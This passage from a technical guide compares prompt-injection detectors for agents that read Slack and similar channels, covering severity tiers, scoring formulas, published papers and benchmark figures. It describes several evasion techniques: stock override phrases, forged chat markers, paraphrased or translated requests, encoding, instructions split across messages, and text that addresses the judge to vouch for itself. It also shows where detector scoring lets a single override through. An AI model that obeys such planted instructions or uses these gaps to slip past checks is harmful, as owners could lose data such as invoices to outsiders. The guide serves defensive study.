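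A detector can also treat disguised text as evidence in itself. MemoryGuard, the part of Microsoft's toolkit that checks text before an agent stores it, raises a high-severity alarm for characters that reverse the text's direction and a medium-severity alarm for words that mix alphabets. These checks catch disguised phrases that no pattern covers. The mixed-alphabet check works less well in groups that write in several languages, where people mix alphabets for ordinary reasons.

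Normalisation only deals with spelling. An attacker can translate the phrase, paraphrase it or ask for something without any preamble, and the four steps above leave all of these unchanged.

### Three ways to grade a match

A list of matched patterns is hard to act on because it doesn't distinguish a quoted phrase from a command to erase a disk. Many projects therefore assign each alarm a severity tier. Three published schemes use almost the same words for their tiers but turn them into decisions in different ways. The first is from IronClaw, an agent platform with a built-in safety layer. The second is from Microsoft's toolkit, which the company's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026) describes as open-source security software for agents built on many frameworks. The third is from ClawNex, which scans the traffic between an agent and its model.

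| | IronClaw | Microsoft | ClawNex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Low to critical | Low to critical, with a confidence from 0 to 1 | Low to critical, combined into a score from 0 to 100 |
| What selects the response | An action written into each rule | A minimum tier and a minimum confidence | The score, or any critical match |
| Outcomes | Warn, review, sanitise, block | Flagged or not flagged | Allow, review, block |

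#### A response written into each rule

In IronClaw, each rule's author chooses a severity tier and an action. "Warn" logs the match and lets the text through, "review" flags it for a person, "sanitise" removes the dangerous parts, and "block" rejects everything. The documentation lists seven built-in rules. Three are critical and block text containing references to password and credential files, private cryptographic keys, or certain destructive or download-and-run shell commands. Code that decodes hidden text is rated high and sanitised. Database deletion commands and unbroken strings of 500 or more characters are rated medium, ten or more links in one message are rated low, and all three only trigger a warning.

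The tier doesn't determine the action. A sample custom rule for US social security numbers is also high, but its action is to block. This makes the scheme flexible, but an owner has to read the action column to know what will happen. In one place, the documentation wrongly says that the policy blocks patterns like a database deletion command in an email, while its own table of rules lists the action as "warn".

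None of the seven rules covers phrases that dismiss earlier instructions. A separate sanitiser removes some known injection markers from outside data. IronClaw always trusts the user's own messages and doesn't apply its injection defences to them. On a messaging channel, the developer still has to decide whose messages count as the user's.

#### A tier and a confidence

Microsoft's detector sorts matches into seven attack types, each with a tier and a confidence:

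| Attack type | Tier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test string from the system prompt appears in the input | Critical | 0.95 |
| Phrase that overrides earlier instructions | High | 0.9 |
| Role play to remove restrictions | High | 0.85 |
| Encoded text, or a request to decode some | High | 0.8–0.85 |
| Claim that the real instructions are different | Medium | 0.8 |
| Claim that the agent agreed to something earlier | Medium | 0.75 |
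| Forged chat-format markers | Medium | 0.7 |

The owner then picks one of three sensitivity settings. "Strict" flags matches with a confidence of at least 0.3, and "balanced", the default, requires at least 0.5. Both include matches in the low tier or above. "Permissive" requires a confidence of at least 0.7 and a tier of high or above.

Every confidence in the table is at least 0.7, so the strict and balanced settings should give the same results for these seven types. They could give different results for custom rules with lower confidences. Only the permissive setting changes the outcome, because its tier requirement excludes all three medium types, including a match at 0.8 that is well above its confidence threshold.

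The types that the permissive setting ignores include forged chat-format markers, which are text that imitates the control tokens between messages. OpenClaw warns that some servers people use to run their own models convert this text into real control tokens, so part of a stranger's message could appear to come from the system. An owner who runs one of these servers and chooses the permissive setting to reduce false alarms would lose the warning about forged markers, even though their set-up is unusually exposed to them. The detector still raises a high alarm if the message also contains a stock override phrase, so the gap matters most when a plainly worded request follows the forged marker.

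The permissive setting still keeps some alarms that will often be false. The printed pattern for encoded text matches any unbroken run of at least twenty letters, digits, plus signs and slashes. The 40-character identifiers that programmers use for versions of their code match it, as do parts of many web addresses. The setting keeps these matches because they are rated high severity, with a confidence of 0.85. A team that shares such identifiers or links in Slack may therefore get more false alarms from this one pattern than from all the medium-severity types that the setting removes.

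#### A score that adds up

ClawNex converts tiers into numbers. A critical match has a weight of 30, a high one 20, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. For each rule that matches, the program multiplies the weight by the rule's confidence and by the number of matches, counting no more than five. It then adds up the results and caps the total at 100:

score = sum of (weight × confidence × number of matches, up to 5)

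A score below 25 means "allow", a score of 60 or more means "block", and any other score means "review". A critical match means "block" at any score. One match of a high-severity rule at confidence 0.9 gives 20 × 0.9 × 1 = 18. The following table continues the calculation for a single high- or medium-severity rule at the same confidence.

| Matches | High rule | Verdict | Medium rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
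| 1 | 18 | Allow | 9 | Allow |
| 2 | 36 | Review | 18 | Allow |
| 3 | 54 | Review | 27 | Review |
| 4 | 72 | Block | 36 | Review |
| 5 or more | 90 | Block | 45 | Review |

Raising the confidence to 1 wouldn't change the first row, because a high match would still score only 20. A message that matches one non-critical rule once is therefore always allowed. ClawNex puts phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" in a category that it grades high to medium, so an attacker who writes the phrase once gets through unless the sentence also matches another rule. It may do so, because the category has 18 rules and some of them probably overlap. One high and one medium match would score 27 and lead to a review.

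Adding up matches makes sense when each one is a separate reason for suspicion. A fake role label, an encoded string and a reference to a credential file are more worrying together in one email than any of them would be alone. But four copies of the same phrase don't provide four separate reasons. An attacker doesn't need to repeat the phrase, while an article about prompt injection may well do so, and the formula would then block the article.

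gloamy avoids this problem by using the strongest match. It checks six categories, each with a fixed score, such as 1.0 for an override phrase and 0.95 for a request to reveal secrets. In blocking mode, it rejects a message if the highest of these scores exceeds a threshold, which is 0.7 by default. One override phrase is enough. The price is that any single bad rule can now block a message by itself, so each rule has to be more reliable.

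The program also reports the average of the six scores, which plays no part in this decision. When it blocks a message for an override phrase, the notice gives a score of 0.17, which an owner would reasonably take for a weak alarm. The threshold's name is also misleading. A comment in the code describes it as a sensitivity, with higher values being stricter, but raising it makes blocking harder, and at 1.0 the program can't block anything. Any message with a semicolon raises a suspicious-content alarm in gloamy, but the alarm's score of 0.6 is too low to block the message at the default threshold.

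### What a tier measures

A severity tier is a label that a rule's author assigns to a pattern, usually before the detector has scanned any real messages. The pattern's text can't determine how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. These are separate quantities, and "critical" could be read as a claim about either.

The probability that a flagged message is an attack depends on what people normally write in the channel. ClawNex has eight rules that detect references to the files where an agent keeps its identity and memory. It grades these rules critical to high, but also marks them as having a high risk of false positives because the agent's own system prompt refers to those files. ClawNex blocks on any critical match, so if an owner turns on blocking without adding an exception, the system prompt itself could trigger a block. The high grades are defensible because an attacker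 who rewrites those files controls the agent permanently, but most of the matches will be innocent.

Microsoft's confidence values have the same limitation, although they look more like probabilities. The detector assigns 0.9 to an override phrase whether it appears in a public Telegram group or a private channel for security researchers, but the share of matches that are real attacks can't be 90 per cent in both.

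How much damage an attack would do depends on the agent. A shell command that deletes every file matters a great deal if the agent can run commands on the owner's computer and not at all if it can only read a calendar. The expected damage from letting a flagged message through is roughly:

expected damage = chance that it is an injection × chance that the agent follows it × damage if it does

A severity tier doesn't provide any of the three. The developer can estimate the first from past alarms, the second from tests of the model, and the third from the list of tools in the session.

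When Microsoft's detector runs into an internal error, such as a malformed pattern, it reports a critical-tier injection regardless of what the message contains. This is a sensible precaution, since an attacker might crash the detector on purpose, but the log should record these cases separately so that nobody counts them as attacks.

A message's severity grade can be very different from the danger it poses, as three invented examples show. All three are posted in a Slack channel read by an agent with access to the company's email.

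- A stranger uses the stock phrase that tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions, then asks it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address.
- A colleague writes that the bot in yesterday's talk fell for this phrase, quotes it word for word and suggests testing the company's own agent.
- A stranger politely asks for the latest invoices to go to the company's new accountant and gives an outside address.

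Microsoft's detector finds the same override pattern in the colleague's harmless message and the crude attack. It rates both as high severity, with a confidence of 0.9, and all three sensitivity settings flag them. The polite request would do the same damage as the crude attack, but it contains none of the phrases that the tutorial lists, so it should pass with no alarm.

The ordering can be worse in ClawNex. If one high-severity rule with a confidence of 0.9 matches the phrase, the crude attack scores 18, the polite request scores 0, and both pass. If the colleague quotes the phrase four times while explaining the talk, that message scores 72 and is the only one to get a "block" verdict.

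A current model is also more likely to act on the polite message. Stock override phrases are familiar from years of published examples, but in the Varonis test a routine-sounding request was enough to get the model to act. A better pattern can't separate such a request from a legitimate one, since the owner might write the same sentence.

### Choosing a response

Logging is the mildest response and the only one in OpenClaw's original module. It doesn't protect the agent from the current message, and it helps later only if someone reads the log and the log contains enough to judge the alarm. Microsoft's detector records a hash of each message (a fixed-length fingerprint) to avoid storing private text. A reviewer can check whether a known message set off an alarm, but can't recover a message from its hash, so they can't tell a false alarm from a real one unless the channel still has the original.

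Sanitising often removes the wrong part of a message. If the detector deletes the stock phrase from the crude attack above, the harmful request to forward the invoices remains, with nothing suspicious left in it. Deletion can also create a new match. If an attacker places a copy of a trigger phrase inside another copy, removing the inner one joins the two halves of the outer one. A program should therefore replace the phrase with a placeholder and scan the result again. IronClaw reports to the calling program whether the sanitiser changed anything, so a cautious developer can reject altered messages.

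Messages marked for review need a reviewer who has time to read them. Microsoft's toolkit includes a queue for human approval of risky actions, and the same design would work equally well for messages. In the tutorial's example, the program refuses an action if the reviewer doesn't respond within five minutes. It can also refuse requests automatically when an agent sends too many within a minute, so that the reviewer isn't worn down into approving everything. An attacker who can cause such a flood may still delay legitimate requests. ClawNex has a review verdict, but according to its documentation, blocking mode rejects only messages that score "block", so those marked for review apparently still reach the model.

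Blocking is the only one of these responses that keeps the whole message from the model, and it works only if the scan happens in time. ClawNex scans before the model receives the prompt, again after the response, and again in the session logs minutes or hours later, but only the first scan can block. A critical alarm from the log scan can help explain what happened, but by then the agent may already have sent an email the attacker wanted. Blocking also discards legitimate messages that set off a false alarm, which does more harm on channels that matter more to their owners. Zeph's source code describes its pattern list as "not a security boundary" and leaves the main enforcement to a component that blocks tools.

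For these reasons, ClawNex starts in a mode that records its verdicts without enforcing them, and it advises owners to review a few days of traffic before turning on blocking. This review is useful only if the developer saves each alarm's rule, tier and original text, with suitable access controls, and has a person decide whether the alarm was an attack. The developer also needs a sample of the messages that raised no alarm, because the polite request for the invoices will be among them.

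## Why a detector makes errors and how to count them

A longer list of phrases wouldn't help with the polite request for the invoices, because whether a sentence is an injection depends on who wrote it and what the user asked the agent to do, and neither can be determined from the sentence alone.

### One Slack post and two requests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, designed a test based on this difference. They gave OpenClaw agents files, emails and Slack posts, each made up of a harmless passage and one added instruction, such as a request to add someone to a channel. The test had two versions, in which the wording of the post was identical. In one, the user asked the agent to send a summary and complete the task described in the post. In the other, the user asked only for the summary.

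Suppose a post describes a task that includes adding a person to a channel. If the user asked an agent to do the task, adding the person is part of the job, but if the user wanted only a summary of the post, it is the result of a prompt injection. A detector that scans only the post receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same verdict. Flagging the post obstructs the user who wanted the task done, while passing it misses the injection.

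Flagging such posts at random doesn't help. If the detector flags each one with probability *q*, it catches a share *q* of the injections and flags the same share of the legitimate tasks. On pairs like these, recall (the share of attacks that a detector flags) always equals the false positive rate. A larger model or more training data can't change this, because the input lacks the information that separates the two cases.

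The number of errors depends on how people use the agent. Suppose that of every 100 users who encounter such a post, 95 want only a summary and 5 want the agent to act on it. Flagging the post every time is then wrong in 5 cases, and passing it every time is wrong in 95. A detector that sees only the post will make at least 5 errors per 100 cases. This minimum could be large for an agent that people use to work through to-do lists.

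Whether a request is an injection can depend on who sent it as well as what it asks for. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email asking for details of a company's stock-market flotation, which may be legitimate from a colleague but an injection from an outsider. They therefore classify an injected instruction in the context of the user's task and the system's rules about whom to trust. A trusted source isn't enough to make an instruction legitimate, since an employee can send a malicious email and the user may not have asked the agent to act on anyone's email.

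A developer could avoid the difficulty by using the detector for an easier task. *No More, No Less* (2026) reproduces a prompt that has a model judge only whether a text contains a direct instruction, which it can usually do from the text alone. But a large share of workplace messages contain instructions, so a "yes" is weak evidence of an attack. In the paper's set-up, a second model removes the flagged content before the agent reads it. If a user had asked for the task in the Slack post, the agent would not see that task.

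### Showing the detector the user's request

Letting the detector see the user's request along with the post removes the contradiction, because the two cases no longer look identical. This can also work in practice, at least for a capable model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an agent running Qwen3.8-27B completed the embedded task 98.5 per cent of the time when the user had asked for it and 1.5 per cent of the time when the user had not, although learning from users' approval later weakened this restraint. However, the injected instructions were plainly worded and were not disguised as part of the user's request.

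Small detectors seem to gain less. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a model of about half a billion parameters to read the user's query together with the retrieved text. One test used 120 pairs in which the same sentence appeared once in genuine documentation and once in a text meant to hijack the assistant. The model classified both halves correctly in 75 per cent of the pairs. A keyword filter did so in 17.5 per cent and a public classifier from the company ProtectAI in 54 per cent, both without seeing the query.

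These pairs share one sentence and differ in the text around it, so they are easier than the Slack pair. If the texts in each pair had been identical, ProtectAI's classifier would have judged no pair correctly. When Rai removed the query from a wider test of 659 records, recall fell only from 99.4 to 98.7 per cent and the false positive rate rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, so most of the signal was in the retrieved text. The labels are also less reliable than one might assume from the scores. A language model wrote the data, and a second model, asked to check the labels, disputed at least one label in roughly half of the pairs.

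Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tried the same idea with general-purpose language models as judges. Each judge saw the user's request and one piece of text returned by a tool, and judged whether the text was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters caught between 54 and 78 per cent of injections on two agent benchmarks. The best specialised classifier caught 82 per cent on one benchmark and 100 per cent on the other without seeing the request. Sheltron, a small classifier, caught fewer injections at the same false positive rate when it was also given the request, though its developers had not documented that use. These benchmarks may understate the value of the request, because their designers didn't build them around texts that are legitimate for one user and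 an attack for another.

The extra information also creates new ways to fail, and the most basic is delegation. Once the user has written "do what the post asks", anything in the post can pass as part of the user's request, including a line that a stranger added a few minutes earlier. The request shows that the user delegated something, but not whether they would have agreed to that line. The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026) treats a response that performs tasks beyond the user's own as a sign of injection, but that sign is absent when the user's task is to do whatever the post asks. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which tests a method of marking untrusted text, reports that the attacks that still succeeded all involved explicit requests to use the data as instructions.

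The gateway must also identify the user's request correctly. The version of OpenClaw in the LivePI tests gave other group members' messages the same role label as the owner's. If a judge took the latest message with that label as the user's request, a stranger in the group could write both the injection and the request that appeared to authorise it.

A judge that follows instructions can also follow instructions written by an attacker. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) added to about 210 malicious texts a short passage that addressed the judge and vouched for the content. The judge's miss rate rose from 71 to 81 per cent. Two conventional classifiers missed fewer of the texts with the passage added, because it resembled the attacks they had learned to recognise. The miss rate of one of them, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, fell from 56 to 4 per cent. The judge had not seen a user's request, but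 showing it one would not stop it from reading the attacker's text.

Some detectors check where an instruction came from and rely less on its wording. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) describes IntentGuard, which lists the instructions a model intends to follow, searches the prompt for the passages most similar to each one, and raises an alert if any of them is in an untrusted section. For the Slack post, it would raise an alert in both cases. This is reasonable if the program then asks the user to confirm, since only the user can say whether the task was part of the request. Its other mode hides the suspicious passage and runs the model again, which would stop the injection but also break the legitimate task.

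### Paraphrase, translation, encoding and split instructions

A detector may miss a message that everyone agrees is an attack. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) explains that a filter has a finite set of patterns, while the number of possible injections is unlimited.

Paraphrasing is the easiest way to disguise an attack. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, point out that an attacker can avoid a keyword rule about transfers by asking the agent to complete a payment process. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) gives some idea of how many attacks pattern matching misses. It tested its detection tool, prompt-shield, on three outside collections of attacks that were not used to design the tool, the largest containing 5,968 attacks. The paper estimates that pattern matching can detect at most about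 35 to 45 per cent of subtle indirect injections.

Patterns written in one language miss injections translated into another, but comparing texts by meaning works better than rewriting the list in fifty other languages. The open-source filter described in PIsberg's *llm-fw* uses a model that covers 100 languages to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares the result with stored examples of injections. A sentence in Urdu should therefore produce numbers similar to those of its English equivalent. Before matching, the filter also tries to decode about eleven disguises, including Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), Morse code and reversed text. These are the developer's own claims, and each decoder handles only the scheme it was written for.

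Chang and colleagues identify the underlying weakness as a difference in ability between the detector and the agent's model, which may understand languages and encodings that a small classifier doesn't. A detector can still catch an encoded message by treating unreadable strings as suspicious, if the owner accepts false alarms on identifiers and links.

An attacker can also spread an instruction over several messages. Suppose a stranger posts on Monday that the accountant's new email address is one that belongs to an outside mailbox. On Wednesday, someone asks the agent to send the accountant the latest invoices. Each message is harmless alone, so a detector that scans them one at a time is unlikely to flag either. But the agent reads both in its session history and sends the invoices to the outside mailbox. Chang and colleagues describe a similar attack on a coding agent, in which one web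 page gets the agent to serve its files on the local machine and a second gets it to expose that server to the internet. To catch such attacks, a detector has to scan the assembled prompt as well as the individual messages, but longer texts cause other problems.

A detector can also miss an injected instruction that applies only under a later condition, such as the user asking to pay an invoice. Some detectors test a text by giving it to a model along with a task whose answer is already known, and raise an alarm if the model answers differently. A conditional instruction may have no effect in such a test because the test doesn't meet the condition.

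### What the formal results prove

Two papers are often cited as proof that filtering can't work. Both prove something narrower, and neither is mainly about prompt injection.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, study a provider that wants to block text according to its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Since people can put programs into prompts, no filter can correctly judge the behaviour of every program it might receive. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and input length, so it does not strictly apply to real computers. They add that checking what a program does is still very hard in practice, as decades of virus detection have shown.

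Their second theorem covers texts of limited length, but only a model's output. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its output that the user describes, such as encrypting it.
- The user may know how to reverse a transformation that the filter doesn't know about.
- If a text is forbidden, its disguised form is also forbidden to anyone who can reverse the disguise.

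Suppose that the provider permits some texts and forbids others. There is always a reversible transformation that turns some forbidden texts into permitted ones. Any of these permitted texts could therefore be an encoded forbidden text, and the filter can't determine whether the recipient has the key to decode it. By the third assumption, the filter must then forbid these texts, which contradicts the supposition that they are permitted. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or to forbid everything.

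The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on the third assumption, which a provider can reject by judging a text as it stands. The setting is also closer to jailbreaking, since a malicious user works with the model to get something past the provider. A detector for prompt injection checks incoming text, and Glukhov and colleagues state that they have no such impossibility result for inputs. Their theorem is more relevant to a filter on an agent's outgoing messages, because an injected instruction could tell the agent to encrypt a file before sending it to an attacker who holds the key. A developer can avoid the theorem's limit by allowing only replies from an approved list, but this makes the agent much less useful.

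Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, do address the filtering of inputs. They use a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that someone can create quickly but that takes a chosen amount of computation to open. The attack hides such a puzzle in ordinary-looking text:

1. A program that writes harmless prompts chooses at random among plausible next words. There must be many such choices, so that there is room to hide something.
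2. The attacker replaces the random choices with choices that encode a puzzle containing a harmful instruction. To a fast filter, the result looks like any other harmless prompt.
3. The target model recovers the puzzle from the choice of words, spends the time needed to solve it and follows the instruction.

Their main theorem is that, for any such source of harmless prompts, some attacker and model exist for which no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have not proved. Two further theorems allow the filter any practical amount of computing time, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

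The limit on the filter's speed is realistic, since a filter that needed as much computation as the model would double the computation for every message. The model is much less realistic. The theorem proves that a vulnerable model exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack that used such a flaw to steal over 60 million dollars. Even so, an ordinary agent doesn't search word choices for puzzles by default, so an attacker would have to explain the decoding in the message, and a detector could flag that explanation.

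*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) comes closer to the Slack example. It considers a model that processes trusted instructions and untrusted content through the same internal representations, and asks how accurately anything could recover the source of a passage from those representations alone. The answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources, which is 0 when they produce exactly the same representations equally often and 1 when they never overlap. If both sources are equally common, the standard formula for the lowest possible error is:

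lowest error rate = ½ × (1 − TV)

If the owner and a stranger write every sentence equally often, the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and the best possible guess is wrong half the time. Any overlap between the sentences they write leaves some error. This result applies only where nothing enforces a separation between the sources. A gateway that records the sender's account outside the text can look up which account sent the message.

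None of these theorems gives the false positive rate or recall of an actual detector. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which proves its own result about policies for model output, states explicitly that infinitely many errors do not imply a minimum average error in actual use or establish how likely or harmful a successful attack is. A filter could be wrong about infinitely many possible messages and almost never receive one of them. The Slack pair is the more practical limit for a messaging agent because it needs no cryptography and arises from posts that anyone can read.

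### Counting alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a channel carries 10,000 messages and 10 of them are attacks. A detector with 90 per cent recall flags 9 attacks and misses 1. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless messages. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, is therefore 9 out of about 109, or roughly 8 per cent.

A developer might set a stricter threshold for blocking than for logging. The following table compares the two on the same traffic.

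| | Ordinary alarm | Blocking tier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacks flagged | 9 | 5 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless messages flagged | About 100 | About 10 |
| Precision | About 8% | About 33% |

Two of every three blocked messages are still harmless, and half of the attacks get through. The general formula uses the share of messages that are attacks (*p*), the recall (*r*) and the false positive rate (*f*):

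precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

It is easier to see what matters if the formula is rearranged as a ratio of real to false alarms:

real alarms ÷ false alarms = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × *r* ÷ *f*

Here, the first fraction is 10 ÷ 9,990, or about one in a thousand. The detector multiplies it by 90 at the ordinary setting (0.9 ÷ 0.01) and by 500 at the blocking setting (0.5 ÷ 0.001). Recall cannot exceed 100 per cent, so raising it from 90 per cent improves the ratio by at most a ninth. Almost all further improvement has to come from a lower false positive rate. For half of the alarms to be real at 90 per cent recall, the detector could flag only 9 of the 9,990 harmless messages.

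The same detector looks very different in another channel:

| Attacks per 10,000 messages | Precision, ordinary alarm | Precision, blocking tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 8% | 33% |
| 100 | 48% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 98% |

Many published test sets contain about as many attacks as harmless texts, or more. Precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to precision in a private Slack channel, where an attack might arrive once a year. Overall accuracy is just as misleading. In the example with 10 attacks, the detector classifies about 9,899 of the 10,000 messages correctly, while a program that never flags anything classifies about 9,990 correctly.

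If every message that reaches the blocking threshold would also have raised an ordinary alarm, the blocking tier removes 5 attacks and 10 harmless messages from the reviewer's queue. That leaves about 94 messages, 4 of which are attacks.

Counting by message can also understate how often false alarms disrupt a user's tasks, because an agent may read many texts for one task. If each harmless text has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and false alarms are independent, a task with 20 such texts has an 18 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). Liu measured this effect on AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces with planted attacks. ProtectAI's second-generation classifier flagged 30 per cent of harmless tool outputs and so interrupted 69 per cent of the tasks.

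### Classifiers and judges on unfamiliar text

A trained classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the owner chooses the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Liu credits PromptShield, a 2025 detection benchmark, with arguing that detectors should be evaluated at low false positive rates, and does so when comparing fifteen detectors and two judges.

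He obtained harmless text by running the correct tool calls for each benchmark task without any language model or attack, then ran the same calls with attacks planted in the data. AgentDojo supplied 585 harmless and 432 injected outputs. τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline, supplied 1,533 harmless and 584 injected outputs, with the attacks planted in product names. BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions, supplied 1,200 and 2,435. The first two columns of results below use each detector's default threshold. The other columns show recall with the threshold set to give 1 per cent false positives on that benchmark.

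| Detector | Harmless flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless flagged, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (large) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (small) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
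| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data explains the difference, because it includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs, many with the same kinds of email and attack as the test. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside product names, PIGuard caught 52 per cent of those it had been trained on and 56 per cent of the others, so training on an attack did not help when the surrounding text was different. Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks, and a search of the agent-style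 datasets used to train it found none of the benchmarks' attacks.

False alarms were more predictable than recall. A detector that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too, but its false alarm rate on ordinary prose didn't predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2 per cent of business emails. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool's two-word confirmation that it had updated a password. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and keeping only the values cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20 to 7 per cent. A developer can make that kind of change for free, but at the 1 per cent setting PIGuard still caught only 3 per cent of attacks.

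All of these attacks came from published collections, and Liu expects lower recall against someone who studies the detector. He also chose each threshold on the same harmless texts he used for scoring, which gave the detectors an advantage. Biswas instead set each threshold to give 1 per cent false positives on a collection of short prompts, then left it unchanged for other kinds of text. On BIPIA's harmless documents, the false positive rate rose to 14.5 per cent for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 40 per cent for ProtectAI v2. Both missed 69 per cent of planted instructions that changed how the model answered, for example by making it reply in another language. A Qwen model acting as a judge missed 80 per cent of them, with almost no false positives.

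The attacks that the detector missed were no weaker than those it caught. Biswas gave all the injected documents to an undefended 7-billion-parameter model, which followed the planted instruction 41 per cent of the time. The rate was 44 per cent for attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had missed and 37 per cent for those it had caught, a difference within the margin of error.

His main finding, that detectors are nearly certain when they miss attacks, is less informative than it appears because he measures confidence as 1 minus the attack score, averaged over the misses. The threshold for the larger Prompt Guard 2 was 0.004, so every miss scored below 0.004 and the average had to exceed 0.996. The low threshold does mean that harmless texts and many attacks both score close to zero, so an owner who reads a score of 0.003 as a 0.3 per cent chance of an attack would be badly misled.

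Further training can improve recall for the wrong reason. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained Prompt Guard 2 on additional attacks hidden in several kinds of text. As recall rose on attacks in Wikipedia articles, the false positive rate on harmless Wikipedia articles rose from 0 to 47 per cent, while it stayed at or below 3 per cent for every other kind of text. The model had apparently learned to treat Wikipedia text itself as a sign of an attack. An average over all sources would have hidden most of this problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can also hide uneven performance. One classifier scored a respectable 0.89 on text from unfamiliar fields, yet it missed many attacks in computer code and raised many false alarms on legal documents.

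Long texts can also cause false positives. DataSentinel, a detector from 2025, uses a specially trained model and the known-answer test described above. According to *PIShield* (2025), it has extremely high false positive rates on long, clean documents. PIShield is a competing method, so an independent test would be more convincing, but if the result holds, DataSentinel would be a poor choice for scanning an agent's whole session history.

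### Harmless messages that contain trigger words

A colleague may quote an override phrase from a talk without meaning it as an instruction. NotInject tests detectors for false positives of this kind, using 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. At thresholds Biswas fixed in advance, ProtectAI v2 flagged 46 per cent of the prompts, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19 per cent, the smaller one flagged 13 per cent, and the Qwen judge flagged only 3 per cent.

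Other judges also do well on this test. *CourtGuard* (2025) tested both a single judge and a group of models that argue the case, using small Llama and Phi models. All four combinations scored above 90 per cent, and both designs reached 99 per cent with Phi. A general-purpose model is trained on a lot of text in which people discuss instructions, which probably helps it recognise a quotation.

This doesn't make judges safe for every channel. PIsberg reports that quoted, translated or fictional override phrases caused the most false alarms from llm-fw's classifier. He added a check that reduces such a block to a warning, but advises against sending all doubtful traffic to a small judge, because the small judge blocked too many harmless messages. NotInject consists of short prompts, so a good score on it may not carry over to a long Slack thread about a security incident.

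### Measuring the rates on a real channel

Since false positive rates vary so much with the text, a developer needs to measure them on a large sample of the agent's own messages and tool outputs. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless messages, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 attack-free outputs in AgentDojo, which is consistent with a true rate of almost 0.9 per cent. To show that a blocking tier's false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

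Recall is harder to measure because real attacks are rare. With 10 attacks in 10,000 messages, catching one more or one fewer changes recall by 10 percentage points. A developer will usually have to plant test attacks in copies of real messages, keeping the messages' original format, and report the results separately for each channel and kind of attack. *Semantic Overlays* recommends also running every test item without its injection, to check whether the measurement counts a success when there was no attack.

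*DriftNet* (2026) labels attempted injections separately from successful ones, in which the agent adopts the planted goal. A detector's recall is usually the share of attempts it flags, while the attack success rate depends on what the agent does, so a developer should record both for each test. The log should also include the user's request. Without it, a reviewer who later finds the Slack post among the alarms will be as unable as the detector to tell whether the alarm was false.

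## Building a boundary marker

With boundary markers, the program marks every text from an outside author in the same way, so it doesn't have to guess whether the text is harmful, as a detector does. It needs only the text's source, which it can usually look up. The model then decides what to do with the text, and it also has the user's request, which a detector often lacks.

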